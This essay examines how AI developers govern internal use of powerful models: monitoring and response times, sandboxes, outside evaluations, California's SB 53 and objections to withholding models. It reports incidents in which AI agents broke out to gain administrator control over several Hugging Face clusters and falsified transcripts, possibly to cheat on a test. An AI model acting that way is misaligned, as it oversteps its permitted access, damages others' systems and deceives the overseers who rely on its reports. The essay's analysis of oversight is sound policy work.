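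Most of the delay now comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide, so stopping the activity could take about an hour. In July, the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level control across several of Hugging Face's clusters, so an hour would have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage. But a model can write out a dangerous protocol in less than a minute, and only a safeguard that blocks the answer or action beforehand, as Anthropic's new classifier is meant to do, would help against that.

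OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on containment, and its frontier training environments no longer have live internet access. During internal deployment, employees can connect a model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on close monitoring. This access lets the model do more useful work but also more damage. It is hard to describe this as highly restricted use, though it may be a sensible way to run a company.

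Outside review has expanded too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. These agreements go well beyond a six-day review after an incident. OpenAI acknowledged that they also support a commitment it made in an accord with the White House.

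The published changes deal much more with agents than with employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their sandboxes and monitors in detail, but a sandbox would not stop an employee from asking the model for help with an attack of their own. The companies have said little about who may start a job with an unrestricted model, how many people must approve it, or who checks what staff ask the model.

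### How frameworks and law treat internal use

Google DeepMind has loosened its rules on misuse by employees since 2024 and now relies on baseline controls such as background checks. Its rules have become stricter for models that could accelerate AI research. In September 2025, the company extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of these models, because a developer could do a lot of harm with them without releasing them. But whether a research model like OpenAI's would qualify for a review depends on how much it could speed up AI research, not directly on how well it can break into computers. Background checks would not have prevented the July incidents, because no employee intended them.

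California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, includes rules on developers' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased model weights and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

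The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It mainly requires a developer to explain its practices and follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require a sandbox, a monitor or a limit on who may use a model.

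Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any from the Hugging Face intrusion. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts might qualify, though a company could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. The main law written for such events may therefore not clearly require a developer to report an intrusion of this size.

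California also sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

### Objections to keeping a model inside

Even perfectly secure internal use would leave one company with a powerful capability. Its executives could use the model to speed up their own research or find flaws in competitors' systems, and outsiders might not know the model existed. Approving fewer people makes leaks less likely but also leaves fewer who could object to how the model is used.

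A developer can answer part of this objection by restricting use of the model without keeping it secret. OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical capability about a month before releasing it, and at least one public office learns about the risks of internal use through the summaries that SB 53 requires. Public release would not remove the imbalance, because staff would still have the version without safeguards while customers had the one that refuses dangerous requests.

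SB 53 summaries and outside evaluations provide only partial oversight. Developers write the summaries themselves, and California keeps them out of public records. The evaluators OpenAI has invited can examine its systems and publish findings, but that doesn't give them the power to refuse a task or stop a training run. To guard against misuse by a company's leaders, someone they can't dismiss needs access to the logs and the authority to suspend use of the model.

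The other objection is that defenders need the model, because the flaws it could find stay unfixed while the developer withholds it. Anthropic and OpenAI give approved users access to their models for this reason. OpenAI also defends limited deployment as a way to discover problems that tests miss, as it did with its long-running model. That argument supports careful use by a small group, which restricted internal use already allows.

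A developer can also help defenders without giving them access to the model. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel produced hundreds of patches, and a company could do the same with an internal model and send the results to whoever maintains the software. This works well for public code, but a bank or hospital would have to let the developer inspect its private systems, and many would refuse. The developer would also accumulate a list of unrepaired flaws that would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

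How much defenders lose therefore depends on the capability. In cybersecurity, a software company can sometimes release a fix within days of learning about a flaw. If a model could design a more dangerous pathogen, giving many laboratories the same ability would help defenders much less, because developing a vaccine and getting it to millions of people takes far longer.
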